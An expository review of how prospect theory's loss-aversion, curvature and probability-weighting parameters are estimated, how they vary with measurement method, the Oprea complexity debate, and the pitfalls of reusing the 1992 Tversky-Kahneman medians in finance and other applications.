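The students in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study required a median gain of $202 to accept a 50-50 gamble with a possible loss of $100. That answer implies a λ of about 1.7 under the study's median estimates of curvature and probability weighting, but 2.02 if v is linear and gains and losses are weighted equally. A user who borrows a λ should therefore also borrow the assumptions about v and w under which the researcher estimated it.

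## Do the values depend on how they are measured?

Prospect theory assumes that a person's value and weighting functions stay the same whatever task a researcher uses to measure them, which economists call procedure invariance. A person whose certainty equivalent for a gamble is $37 should choose the gamble over a sure $36 and turn it down for a sure $38, and both tasks should give the same parameters. In practice the estimates change with the task, and since 2024 economists have argued about whether the estimates measure attitudes to risk at all.

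### Choice lists and single choices

In their meta-analysis, Imai and colleagues found that measurement method accounts for more than a third of the variation they could explain in curvature and in sensitivity, and about a tenth in elevation. Their baseline is binary choice, where a person picks one of two options and then sees a new pair. The table shows how estimates from other methods differ from that baseline, after adjusting for the other recorded features of each study.

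| Method | Curvature exponent | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Choice list of sure amounts | 0.25 higher | 0.17 lower |
| Bisection (successive choices that close in on indifference) | 0.09 higher | 0.09 lower |
| Matching (the person states the amount) | 0.07 higher | 0.01 lower |
| Choice list of probabilities | 0.05 higher | 0.04 higher |
| Menu of several gambles | 0.30 lower | no difference |

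The differences for lists of probabilities are not statistically significant, and over half of the menu estimates come from a single study in which earnings also depended on skill. The figures for lists of sure amounts are much better supported. These lists also give higher weighting functions, while matching gives lower ones.

The gap between lists and binary choices is large enough to change the predicted attitude to risk. If the gap were split evenly around the overall averages, lists would give an exponent of about 0.80 and a sensitivity of 0.60, and binary choices would give 0.55 and 0.77. With the average elevation of 0.98, a 5% chance of $100 would be worth $9 under the list parameters and $1 under the binary-choice parameters. A 95% chance would be worth $82 and $83 respectively. So only the list parameters would predict the risk seeking for unlikely gains that prospect theory was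 partly built to explain.

Lists in which the probability varies from row to row can even suggest that people are oversensitive to probability, with s above 1. One possible cause is that answers drift towards the middle of a list, which makes careless people look insensitive when the rows are sure amounts but oversensitive when the rows are probabilities. For example, a person who values every gamble at its expected value, but whose answers drift a fifth of the way towards the middle, would say that an 18% chance of $100 is as good as a sure $10 and that an 82% chance is as good as a sure $90. Those answers imply an s of 1.45.

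None of these comparisons shows that the method causes the difference, because the studies differ in other ways. Researchers who use binary choices often fit a logit rule, which can push α down to match the pattern of errors, while those who use lists can fit certainty equivalents directly. Imai and colleagues could control only for the features they had coded. Their data also show how comparing different studies can mislead. Across all the estimates, mean sensitivity is slightly higher for gains (0.73) than for losses (0.71), but studies that estimated both usually found higher sensitivity for losses.

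Researchers can avoid this problem by presenting the same choices in different formats, as Ranoua Bouchouicha and co-workers did in 2024 with lists and binary choices. According to Imai and colleagues, the 2024 results support a causal interpretation of the gap between binary choices and certainty equivalents.

### Pricing a gamble and choosing it

Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund, in *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, compared two methods using the same gambles and the same people, 96 students at the University of New Mexico. The students received $22 in cash for each task and could win or lose $20. In the choice task, they chose between a gamble and its expected value. In the pricing task, they stated the most they would pay to play a gamble with a gain, or to avoid one with a loss. A randomly drawn price then determined whether they paid, which gave them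 a reason to state their true value. Sixty-four students began with the choice task and 32 with the pricing task.

The table gives the results from each group's first task, together with certainty equivalents calculated from the 1992 medians.

| Gamble | Expected value | Calculated from 1992 medians | Mean price | Chose the gamble over its expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance to win $20 | $2 | $2.96 | $4.90 | 50% |
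| 80% chance to win $20 | $16 | $11.35 | $12.20 | 56% |
| 10% chance to lose $20 | −$2 | −$2.67 | −$5.70 | 69% |
| 80% chance to lose $20 | −$16 | −$12.67 | −$12.60 | 41% |

The mean prices show the fourfold pattern, and for the two likely outcomes they are close to the calculated values. The choices do not show the pattern. A person with the 1992 medians would take the gambles in the first and last rows and refuse the other two. The students were evenly split on the first and leaned against the prediction on the rest, although only the result for the unlikely loss differs significantly from an even split. All four parts of the pattern appeared in the prices of 10 of the 32 students who priced first, and in the choices of 4 of the 64 who chose first, which is the number expected if every choice were made by tossing a coin.

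Harbaugh and colleagues suggest that people who find pricing difficult may use a rule of thumb, such as starting halfway between the best and worst outcomes and moving towards the more likely one. This rule overprices unlikely outcomes and underprices likely ones, so it produces the fourfold pattern for both gains and losses. Limits on the possible prices could have the same effect. The pricing and choice tasks also differ for gains, because a student who pays for a gamble can end up losing money.

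Each student chose only once between each gamble and its expected value, which shows the direction of a preference but not its strength. People who are nearly risk neutral may choose more or less at random. But that cannot reconcile the 1992 medians with the results. Under those medians, an 80% chance of $20 is worth almost $5 less than a sure $16, yet more than half of the students chose the gamble.

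### Do a person's answers repeat, and do they predict new choices?

Answers also vary when the task stays the same. In the 1992 experiment, certainty equivalents for different gambles of the same type had an average correlation of 0.41. If the errors are independent, a person's average answer to ten gambles of one type would correlate at about 0.87 with their average answer to ten others. A few dozen questions can therefore measure quite reliably how much someone likes unlikely gains. The parameters are harder to estimate precisely, because curvature shows up only in small differences between answers.

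Choices between pairs of gambles are also unstable. Harbaugh and colleagues report that John Hey and Chris Orme gave people 100 such choices, repeated them a week later and found many differences. In Harbaugh and colleagues' own experiment, students could review their answers within the same session, and only 19 of the 96 left them all unchanged.

Comparing a person's parameters between two sessions can exaggerate the instability. Suppose someone's answers give the 1992 medians one week, and an exponent of 0.70 with undistorted probabilities the next. As an earlier example showed, both sets of parameters imply a value of $37 for an even chance of $100, and they differ mainly for unlikely and very likely prizes. Testing whether the first week's parameters predict the second week's answers is therefore more informative. Scheibehenne and Pachur did this over a one-week interval and found that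 hierarchical estimates, which looked more stable, predicted no better than estimates made separately for each person. Richard's test on held-out choices found that individual weighting functions do improve predictions.

Both tests used the same kind of question for fitting and for prediction. Answers can differ when the kind of question changes, as they did in Harbaugh and colleagues' experiment. Of the 32 students who priced first, 81% stated prices that implied risk seeking for an 80% chance of losing $20. When these students then chose between that gamble and a sure loss of $16, only 28% took the gamble.

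### Can noise look like a preference?

One explanation for these results is that people perceive or process numbers imprecisely, and their attempts to cope with this produce the patterns prospect theory describes. Imai and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford, in which noisy perception of numbers accounts for apparent risk aversion over small stakes.

A simple version works as follows. A person sees an amount of money and registers its logarithm with a random error. Because the person knows roughly how large the amounts in the experiment are, their best guess lies between what they registered and a typical amount. This is the same adjustment that hierarchical estimation makes to an uncertain individual estimate. If S is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the amounts and e is that of the error, the person keeps a fraction

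α = S²/(S² + e²)

of the difference from the typical amount. The median guess is then proportional to the true amount raised to the power α. Suppose the person weights these guesses by the true probabilities and simply wants the highest expected value. They will be indifferent between a sure c and a chance p of x when c/x = p^(1/α). This is exactly the equation for someone who sees the amounts perfectly but has a value function with exponent α.

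An error 0.37 times the spread of the logarithms of the amounts gives the 1992 exponent of 0.88, and an error 0.70 times that spread gives the meta-analytic 0.67. In this model, the exponent depends on the experiment as well as on the person. If the logarithms were spread twice as widely and the error stayed the same, the person with an exponent of 0.67 would have one of 0.89.

The same reasoning, applied to the log odds of a probability, produces the linear-in-log-odds weighting function. Its sensitivity s is the fraction of the registered log odds that the person keeps, and its elevation depends on which probabilities the person expects to see. Imai and colleagues cite several models that derive probability weighting from such frictions.

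The model shows how noise could produce these numbers, but not whether it does. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber provided more direct evidence in 2023. They measured how unsure people are about their own answers, which they call cognitive uncertainty, and found that it predicts sensitivity to probability in choice lists. If people who doubt their answers respond less to changes in probability, insensitivity looks more like difficulty with the question than a taste for long shots.

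But people can doubt a choice for other reasons. In *When Are Decisions Improvable*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) asked 600 people why they were less than fully confident in some of their choices. For 50% of choices between gambles, the most important reason was that the option they had picked was risky and might turn out badly. Reasons that imply a possibly poor decision, such as having misunderstood the options, came first for only 22%. They came first for 52% in similar tasks without risk, so people were willing to give such reasons when they applied. When Bernheim and colleagues used a more precise question from Enke's later work, the 22% rose to 38%. They also found that low confidence in choices between gambles went with stronger, not weaker, responses to changes in the amounts and probabilities. They accept that the correlations Enke and Graeber found may be real, but they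 object to reading low confidence as evidence that people think they have made a mistake.

### Gambles without the risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tried to separate risk from difficulty by removing the risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes of money. For a 90% chance of $25, for example, 90 boxes contained $25 and 10 were empty. The gamble paid the contents of one box drawn at random, while its "deterministic mirror" paid the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. The on-screen descriptions were otherwise the same. Someone who likes or dislikes risk can reasonably value the gamble above or below its expected value, but valuing the mirror at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake.

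In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 gambles and 12 mirrors, using choice lists with $1 steps. Five of the gambles offered a chance of gaining $25, at different probabilities, and another five carried a chance of losing $25. The fourfold pattern also appeared in the mirrors, where it was on average 97% as strong as in the gambles.

In the other two tasks, which measured loss aversion, participants said what gain would make up for a 50% chance of losing $10 or $15. Assuming no curvature or probability weighting, their answers implied a λ between 1.5 and nearly 2. In the mirror version, a gain of $14 and a loss of $10 average out to a sure payment of $2. Many participants turned such payments down, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong as in the gambles.

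The people who deviated most from expected value in the gambles also tended to do so in the mirrors. The correlation was 0.68 for the average size of the deviations and 0.62 for deviations in the direction that prospect theory predicts. Oprea found that 59% of participants showed the pattern at least as strongly in the mirrors as in the gambles, and 14% showed it only in the gambles. Simplifying the arithmetic by using four boxes instead of 100 had little effect. University students offered five times the incentives were closer to expected value in both tasks, and their mirrors showed 82% of the fourfold pattern and 54% of the loss aversion.

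Oprea also repeated the experiment with stated prices instead of choice lists. For both gambles and mirrors, this strengthened the fourfold pattern at high probabilities and weakened loss aversion. Changing the method moved people's valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. Oprea concludes that the patterns are largely mistakes caused by complexity, meaning the effort or difficulty of working out what something is worth, and that they reveal little about how people feel about risk.

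### Did the participants understand the mirrors?

The main criticism came from Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu, who reanalysed the data. In *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment* (2025), they argue that the experiment confused people. Before the tasks, participants answered four questions about a gamble and four about its mirror, with three possible answers to each, and could try again after a mistake. Three quarters made at least one error. Among those who made none, the median person valued the mirrors at their expected value and the gambles as prospect theory predicts.

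Simonsohn, writing on the blog Data Colada, gave a second sign that Oprea's participants were confused. About 21% of them valued a 10% chance of something good more highly than a 90% chance of it, or made a similar error, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even participants who had answered all the comprehension questions correctly made such errors 12.4% of the time.

Simonsohn argues that careless answers produce the fourfold pattern by themselves, because they tend towards the middle of the list. If the same people are careless in both tasks, their errors will also be correlated, even when they don't think about gambles and mirrors in the same way.

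In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea argues that their result depends on using the median. Among participants who made no errors, the *mean* valuation of the mirrors still differs from expected value in the predicted direction in every task, and mirrors and gambles are still correlated. About 75% of the deviations from expected value are in that direction. The training questions were meant to teach people the rules, and errors fell sharply during training, so dropping everyone who made one error excludes many who went on to understand the task. Oprea adds that the argument rests on the direction of the errors in mirrors and on the correlation, and never required identical answers for gambles and mirrors.

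The direction of the errors supports prospect theory less strongly than it seems to. If answers were spread evenly at random over a list from $0 to $25, they would fall on prospect theory's side of expected value 90% of the time for the 10% and 90% gambles, and 75% of the time for the 25% and 75% gambles. The average is about 83%, so a figure of 75% could come from a minority of people answering at random. Such answers also distort the mean more than any other statistic, but the median can equal expected value even when a large minority make systematic errors.

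Binary choices avoid this problem, because random answers lead to an even split instead of the fourfold pattern, but the evidence from them is mixed. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between gambles. Wu found large differences, with people taking more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the options were gambles, but not when they were mirrors. About half took the 10% gamble, so Wu's results do not perfectly fit prospect theory either.

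### The 2026 experiments

Bernheim and colleagues tested for the confusion directly, with over 4,000 participants. In their basic task, a person chose between a chance of $30 and a sure amount, which was $1 above or below the gamble's expected value. An expected-value maximizer would choose the sure amount half the time, so choosing it more often indicates risk aversion. A second version multiplied the probabilities of both options by 0.2. People then usually become more willing to take the riskier option, which is the reversal Allais noticed. The last two columns of the table give this shift in percentage points. In the riskless versions, each option paid a fixed amount that the participant had to calculate.

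| Condition | Chose the sure amount, gambles | Chose the sure amount, riskless | Shift, gambles | Shift, riskless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 76% | 64% | 17 | 14 |
| Filled in a table of payoffs before choosing | 74% | 55% | 15 | 6 |
| Oprea's way of describing the options | 78% | 60% | 14 | 4 |
| The same, with a reminder that there is no risk | 76% | 53% | 10 | 2 |

Without a prompt, the riskless tasks reproduce most of the pattern, as Oprea's did. Once people have to think about the payoffs, or read that there is no risk, the pattern nearly disappears from the riskless tasks but largely remains in the gambles. In 12% of the riskless tasks, participants described an option as risky. In those tasks they chose the "sure" amount 71% of the time, compared with 53% in the other riskless tasks.

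Bernheim and colleagues found that people who made no errors in the training questions showed slightly more risk aversion in the gambles. They should have shown less if, as Oprea had suggested, the errors identify inattentive people, who take the same shortcuts in both kinds of task. Bernheim and colleagues also found that the errors predicted later misunderstandings, even though participants had received corrections. In one experiment, 82% of participants said they did calculations in the riskless tasks, against 48% in the gambles. This difference makes it unlikely that the two tasks involve the same way of thinking.

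These experiments are the strongest evidence against Oprea's interpretation, but they test risk aversion and the Allais reversal in binary choices, while Oprea's main results concern the fourfold pattern and loss aversion in choice lists, where answers can drift further towards the middle. Participants still made objective mistakes in 27% of the riskless choices with the reminder, so complexity clearly matters, even if the mistakes no longer resembled risk aversion.

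Other evidence for the complexity account does not depend on mirrors. Imai and colleagues report that Oprea and Vieider showed people the probabilities of gambles and then gave them samples of the outcomes, and the insensitivity to probability disappeared. The samples added no new information, so the insensitivity should have remained if it came from a stable weighting function. But people who learn probabilities only from samples often show the opposite of the usual distortion, so the samples may have offset the distortion without removing its cause.

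### What follows from each view

If the critics are right, the curvature and weighting parameters can still describe how people feel about risk, provided those people understand the task. In that case, Oprea's mirrors show that a confusing experiment can produce results that look like prospect theory, and researchers should check comprehension, count incoherent answers and include in their models errors that drift towards the middle of a list. But procedure invariance would still fail, because Harbaugh and colleagues' students contradicted their own prices for ordinary gambles, and the gap between choice lists and binary choices does not depend on mirrors either.

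If Oprea is right, the parameters still summarize behavior. Oprea's short reply to Data Colada stresses that prospect theory has always been a descriptive theory, so the dispute is over what it describes. But the consequences for advice and policy would be large. Someone with the 1992 medians would pay up to $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100, which is $3 more than the average loss. The extra $3 is well spent if it reflects a real dislike of the risk. If it reflects trouble in valuing the gamble, the person overpays by $3, and explaining the odds might prevent that. A policy that used λ or the weighting function to measure what people want would build the mistake into its goals. The same distortions should appear in decisions without any risk, such as comparing bills made up of many separate charges.

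## Why did the 1992 medians become the default, and what happens when they are used that way?

Many researchers who apply prospect theory take its parameters from the 1992 article instead of estimating them, for example when they calculate what return investors will demand on shares. In *Parameter Interactions in Cumulative Prospect Theory in Relation to Probability Weighting*, Babula and Park (2025) write that some researchers treat the medians as the estimates of a representative person or as a benchmark. They cite two examples from finance, Barberis and Huang (2008) and Barberis, Mukherjee and Wang (2016).

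### Why researchers copied these numbers

The best-documented reason is that the set is complete. Tversky and Kahneman published the theory, the formulas and all five numbers in one article, so a reader could calculate the value of any gamble from it. Few later studies allow this. Harrison and Swarthout list 27 later experiments, published up to 2016, that claim to estimate the theory. By their list, only nine include mixed gambles, which are needed to estimate λ, and one of those assumes that people do not distort probabilities. Imai and colleagues also found that few studies report all the curvature and weighting parameters for both gains and losses.

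The 1992 weighting function is also easy to use because it needs only one number for gains and another for losses. It accounts for 34.6% of the estimates that Imai and colleagues collected, more than any other formula. These studies estimated their own exponents, so this is evidence that the formula is popular but not that researchers copied 0.61. Still, someone who already uses the formula can insert 0.61 without having to find an elevation parameter as well.

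Benartzi and Thaler (1993) used the medians in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle* and wrote that they could be considered as describing "the representative decision maker". They also called a fixed set of parameters "a helpful discipline", because it prevented them from picking whatever values fitted their data best. This is a good reason, since a model with five free parameters can match many facts, and a match is more impressive when the numbers come from an unrelated experiment.

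Precedent and reputation probably mattered too, but their influence is harder to document. Benartzi and Thaler's reference list still gives the 1992 article as forthcoming, and they thank both Tversky and Kahneman for their help, so the numbers reached finance through people close to the original work. Later users could then cite finance papers as well as the experiment. Some borrowed values also look like new evidence. *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?* (Blavatskyy, 2005) tabulates estimates from eight well-known studies and lists an exponent of exactly 0.88 for both the 1992 article and a 1995 article by Tversky and Craig Fox. The second figure was probably carried over from the first, so a reader who counts both will think that two studies agree.

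### Uses in finance

Benartzi and Thaler wanted to explain the equity premium puzzle. Since 1926, American shares had returned about 7% a year after inflation and Treasury bills less than 1%. In the standard model, investors would demand such a large gap only if they were extraordinarily risk averse. A person that risk averse would trade an even chance of consuming $50,000 or $100,000 for a guaranteed $51,209.

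Benartzi and Thaler's explanation combines loss aversion with frequent checking. Shares often lose money over a month but seldom over 20 years, so a loss-averse investor who looks often will find them less attractive than one who looks rarely. They asked how often an investor with the 1992 medians would have to evaluate a portfolio to find shares and bonds equally attractive. For each period from 1 to 18 months, they drew 10,000 returns at random from the records of 1926 to 1990, ranked them, and calculated their value under prospect theory. The two were equally attractive at 11 to 12 months. An investor who evaluated once a year would put about half of the portfolio in shares, close to what many pension savers did. The published version, Benartzi and Thaler (1995), has more than 1,100 citations on EconPapers.

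Benartzi and Thaler checked which parameters the result depended on. When they replaced the decision weights with the true probabilities, the evaluation period fell from 11 or 12 months to 10. When they also removed the curvature of the value function and kept λ at 2.25, it fell to 8 months. Getting back to 12 months in this simpler model required a λ of 2.77. So loss aversion produces most of the result, and a λ of 1.8 in the simpler model would imply that investors check more often than every eight months. The estimate of λ also depends on the rest of the model, since the same returns and the same yearly check require 2.25 in one version and 2.77 in the other.

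In other applications, the parameter values can determine even the direction of the prediction. Barberis, Jin and Wang (2020), in *Prospect Theory and Stock Market Anomalies*, built a model of share prices around the 1992 formulas and compared it with 23 patterns in returns that standard theory does not explain. In their model, loss aversion makes investors demand a higher return on volatile shares. Probability weighting makes them accept a lower return on shares that offer a small chance of a very large gain. Curvature makes them demand a higher return on shares that have already made them a profit. Shares in small companies are more volatile, which should raise their returns, but they also offer more chances of a large gain and have smaller past profits, which should lower them. Whether the model predicts higher or lower returns for these shares depends on the sizes of the three effects,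 and therefore on the parameters. The model accounts for 14 of the 23 patterns, but does poorly on the returns of small companies.

The formulas can be used with values other than the 1992 medians. Barberis and colleagues themselves plot the value function with α = 0.5 and λ = 2.5 to illustrate the theory. *Prospect Theory in the Field*, a study of how investors choose mutual funds, starts from the standard experimental values and then estimates the parameters that best fit the investors' choices. Its estimate of λ is 1.824, below what it calls the "traditional consensus" of 2.25 and above the 1.31 of the smaller meta-analysis.

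### Long shots, favourites and the Allais choices

The medians came from gambles with prizes of up to $400 and probabilities between 1% and 99%. Problems arise when researchers apply them to other decisions. In *A Further Examination of Cumulative Prospect Theory Parameterizations*, Neilson and Stowe (2002) found that none of the published formulas and estimates they examined could account for both gambling on unlikely gains and the choices in the Allais paradox. Parameters that implied reasonable amounts of gambling and insurance also tended to imply that people would pay large premiums to avoid risk. Neilson and Stowe concluded that the formulas were not suitable for applied work.

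The Allais example at the start of this report illustrates the conflict. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 98% chance of $5 million. With the 1992 medians, the 98% chance has a weight of 0.87 and $5 million has 4.1 times the value of $1 million. The gamble therefore has 3.6 times the value of the sure $1 million, and someone with these parameters would turn down any sure amount below about $4.3 million to keep it. With the same probability weighting, they would take the $1 million only if α were below 0.086. But someone with that exponent would pay less than a millionth of a cent for a 5% chance of $100.

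The medians do better when the prizes are closer together. They imply that a person will take a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000 but switch to the larger prize when both probabilities are divided by four, the kind of reversal Allais noticed. The failure with millions may also arise because the power function is too close to linear at amounts thousands of times larger than any the students saw. Either way, researchers cannot assume that the 1992 medians reproduce the behavior prospect theory is known for explaining.

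Betting on favourites causes a similar problem. *Cumulative prospect theory and gambling* argues that the theory can explain bets on long shots at unfair odds but not bets on likelier outcomes. With the 1992 medians, a person would accept a 1% chance of winning at odds of only 64 to 1, although fair odds are 99 to 1. But they would refuse every fair bet with a chance of winning between about 4% and 100%. To risk $100 on a 75% favourite, they would want a possible gain of $119, when a fair bet offers $33. The paper proposes making loss aversion weaker for stakes that are small relative to wealth, and the distortion of probabilities stronger for losses than for gains. A single λ for all stakes rules out the first change.

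### The St Petersburg paradox returns

Blavatskyy found a more basic problem in the coin-tossing game that led Bernoulli to the idea of diminishing usefulness. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the player receives $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The prize 2ⁿ has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, so each prize adds $1 to the expected value, which is infinite. In cumulative prospect theory the weight of the prize 2ⁿ is w⁺(2¹⁻ⁿ) − w⁺(2⁻ⁿ). For small probabilities the 1992 function is close to p^γ, and the value of the game is therefore approximately

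V ≈ (2^γ − 1) × Σ 2^((α − γ)n)

The sum is finite only if α is smaller than γ. With α = 0.88 and γ = 0.61, each term is about 21% larger than the one before, so the game has infinite value. The value function curves too slightly to offset the overweighting of the remote prizes. In Blavatskyy's table, the estimates from six of the eight studies also give the game infinite value.

The problem remains when the prizes are limited, as they must be in practice. If the prize stops growing at $1,048,576, which the player receives if the first 19 tosses are all tails, the expected value is $21, but a person with the 1992 median parameters would pay about $334 to play.

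Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*, showed that a gamble can have a finite expected value and still have infinite value under the theory. This cannot happen under expected utility theory with a concave utility function. For example, if the probability of winning more than x dollars is x^(−1.4) for every x above 1, the average prize is $3.50, but a person with the 1992 median parameters would pay any price to play.

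Only gambles whose largest prizes become improbable slowly can have infinite value. Rieger and Wang prove that the value is finite if the outcomes are bounded, or if large outcomes become improbable exponentially fast, as in a normal distribution. With the 1992 medians, any gamble with finite variance also has finite value, which is simpler to check. The laboratory gambles and most models of share returns have finite variance, but models of lotteries, disasters or fortunes may not.

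The possible remedies have drawbacks. One remedy is to require that α be smaller than γ, but a person who meets this condition is also risk averse about sufficiently unlikely prizes. The meta-analytic averages for gains barely meet it. A person with those averages would pay about $750 for the unlimited game, and about three quarters of the game's value to that person would come from prizes of more than $2 trillion.

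Another remedy is a bounded value function, which limits how much any prize can be worth. *Cumulative prospect theory and gambling* objects that, with the usual degree of loss aversion, such a function predicts that people will absurdly refuse bets with an infinite possible gain. Rieger and Wang also propose a new weighting function that does not become infinitely steep near 0 and 1. It solves the problem for every gamble with a finite expected value, but researchers would have to estimate its parameters from scratch.

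### Errors in moving values between models

A common error is to use 0.61 in a weighting function other than the 1992 one. The table shows the results for three functions with an exponent of 0.61, α = 0.88 and, where the function has an elevation parameter, δ = 1.

| Weighting function | 5% chance of $100 | 50% chance of $100 | 95% chance of $100 | 0.1% chance of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 form | $10 | $37 | $77 | $81 |
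| Linear in log odds | $11 | $45 | $84 | $82 |
| Prelec | $11 | $40 | $83 | $249 |

The three functions nearly agree at 5%. At 50%, the linear-in-log-odds function removes more than half of the risk aversion. Prelec's function triples the price of the lottery ticket in the last column, which has an expected value of $10. All three curves have an inverse-S shape, but 0.61 is a good estimate only for the function Tversky and Kahneman used to estimate it.

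Combining λ from one study with curvature from another is just as risky. Harrison and Swarthout's λ of 1.34 came with unequal exponents, so a loss of $35 counted 2.3 times as much as an equal gain. If a researcher puts 1.34 into the 1992 value function, a loss counts only 1.34 times as much as an equal gain at every stake. The researcher would then report weak loss aversion, although the data behind the 1.34 imply strong loss aversion at the stakes used.

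λ also depends on how the researcher treats probabilities. Babula and Park review a 2012 study by Andreas Glöckner and Thorsten Pachur, who fitted several versions of the theory to the same choices and obtained values of λ from 1.05 to 1.99. Giving losses their own weighting function consistently lowered λ, as probabilistic loss aversion would predict.

Treating the medians as a typical person leads to a different kind of error. Harrison and Swarthout write that anyone who casually uses the estimates as statistically representative "must not care about rigor". Possibly no student had all five median values, which matters most when a model predicts how many people will do something. In 1992 the median student wanted a possible gain of $202 to risk losing $100 on a coin toss, so at least half of the students would have accepted that bet. A person with all five median values would refuse any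 gain below $274, so a model that gives everyone those values predicts that nobody would accept it.

Assuming identical investors can also cause problems in a model of a market. Barberis and colleagues give all investors the same preferences and wealth. In most models, such investors would hold the same portfolio, but with prospect theory, for the wide range of parameters they tried, there were no prices at which everyone would want the same holdings. When the expected return on a share falls slightly, the best amount to hold can jump from more than the available supply to less. They therefore let identical investors hold different portfolios that they like equally well.

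Numbers also change when they are copied. Harrison and Swarthout print the 1992 λ as 2.22 instead of 2.25. Blavatskyy lists Camerer and Ho's exponent as 0.37, as do Rieger and Wang, but Booij and colleagues list it as 0.22. The two figures may come from different fits in the same article, and a researcher who copies one from a list cannot tell which formula and data it belongs to.

### The case for keeping the default

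The medians still have advantages. If several papers use the same parameter values, differences between their predictions come from the models, so readers can compare the models directly. Fixed values also limit a researcher's freedom to search for ones that give the desired result, as Benartzi and Thaler pointed out.

The 1992 medians are also not extreme. The average λ in the larger meta-analysis is only 13% below the median of 2.25, and the average parameters from Imai and colleagues give nearly the same certainty equivalent as the medians for an even chance of winning $100.

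There is also no complete replacement for the 1992 medians. Imai and colleagues left λ out, so anyone who wants a full set of averages has to take λ from another meta-analysis, and mixing sources in this way causes the errors described above. The 1992 parameters at least came from one group of people and one fitting procedure. They are a reasonable choice for gambles with probabilities between 5% and 95% and prizes of up to a few hundred dollars, especially if the gambles involve only gains or only losses. The case for using them is much weaker for rare events, very large amounts and predictions about the share of people who will accept a risk.

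### Choosing values for a new application

Researchers who have data on the choices they want to explain can estimate the parameters themselves, as *Prospect Theory in the Field* does. They can also change the formulas. Balcombe and Fraser use a value function that lets each person be risk seeking when the stakes of a mixed gamble are small, which a power function with λ above 1 tends to prevent. They argue that a wish for simple models should not commit researchers to tight restrictions. Others have to borrow, and can reduce the errors with a few checks:

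1. Decide which parameters matter. Only mixed gambles, for instance, require a λ.
2. Take the whole set from one study, together with its formulas and its unit of money. Prefer a study whose probabilities, stakes and type of question resemble the application, and read the numbers in the original article.
3. Calculate a few certainty equivalents by hand, including one for the rarest event in the application. If the outcomes have no upper limit, check that the variance is finite.
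4. Repeat the calculation with a second set, such as the meta-analytic averages, and then with values spread around it. Change the parameters together as well as one at a time, and report which of them the conclusion depends on.
5. If the question is how many people will do something, use a distribution of parameters or a mixture of types instead of one person.

An insurance example shows how much the last two steps can matter. The table gives the most a household would pay for full cover against a 1% chance of losing $10,000, an expected loss of $100. All rows after the first use the linear-in-log-odds function with the average elevation of 0.98. The last four rows move the average exponent for losses, 0.71, and the average sensitivity, 0.68, up or down by one standard deviation, assuming that the exponent varies between studies as much for losses as for gains.

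| Parameters | β | Weighting | Highest premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 medians | 0.88 | γ⁻ 0.69 | $255 |
| Meta-analytic averages | 0.71 | s 0.68 | $112 |
| Less curvature, less sensitivity | 0.91 | s 0.55 | $560 |
| Less curvature, more sensitivity | 0.91 | s 0.81 | $160 |
| More curvature, less sensitivity | 0.51 | s 0.55 | $58 |
| More curvature, more sensitivity | 0.51 | s 0.81 | $6 |

At a price of $150, the household buys the policy under the 1992 medians but declines it under the average parameters. The four variations give premiums from $6 to $560, so a conclusion based on the $255 premium alone is not secure. The average of those four premiums is $196, again well above the $112 that the average parameters give.

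If 20% of households come close to maximizing expected value, as in the Swiss and Chinese samples of Bruhin and colleagues, those households would pay only about $100 for the policy. One household in five would therefore decline it at $150, even if all the others had exactly the 1992 medians, whereas the medians alone imply that every household buys it.
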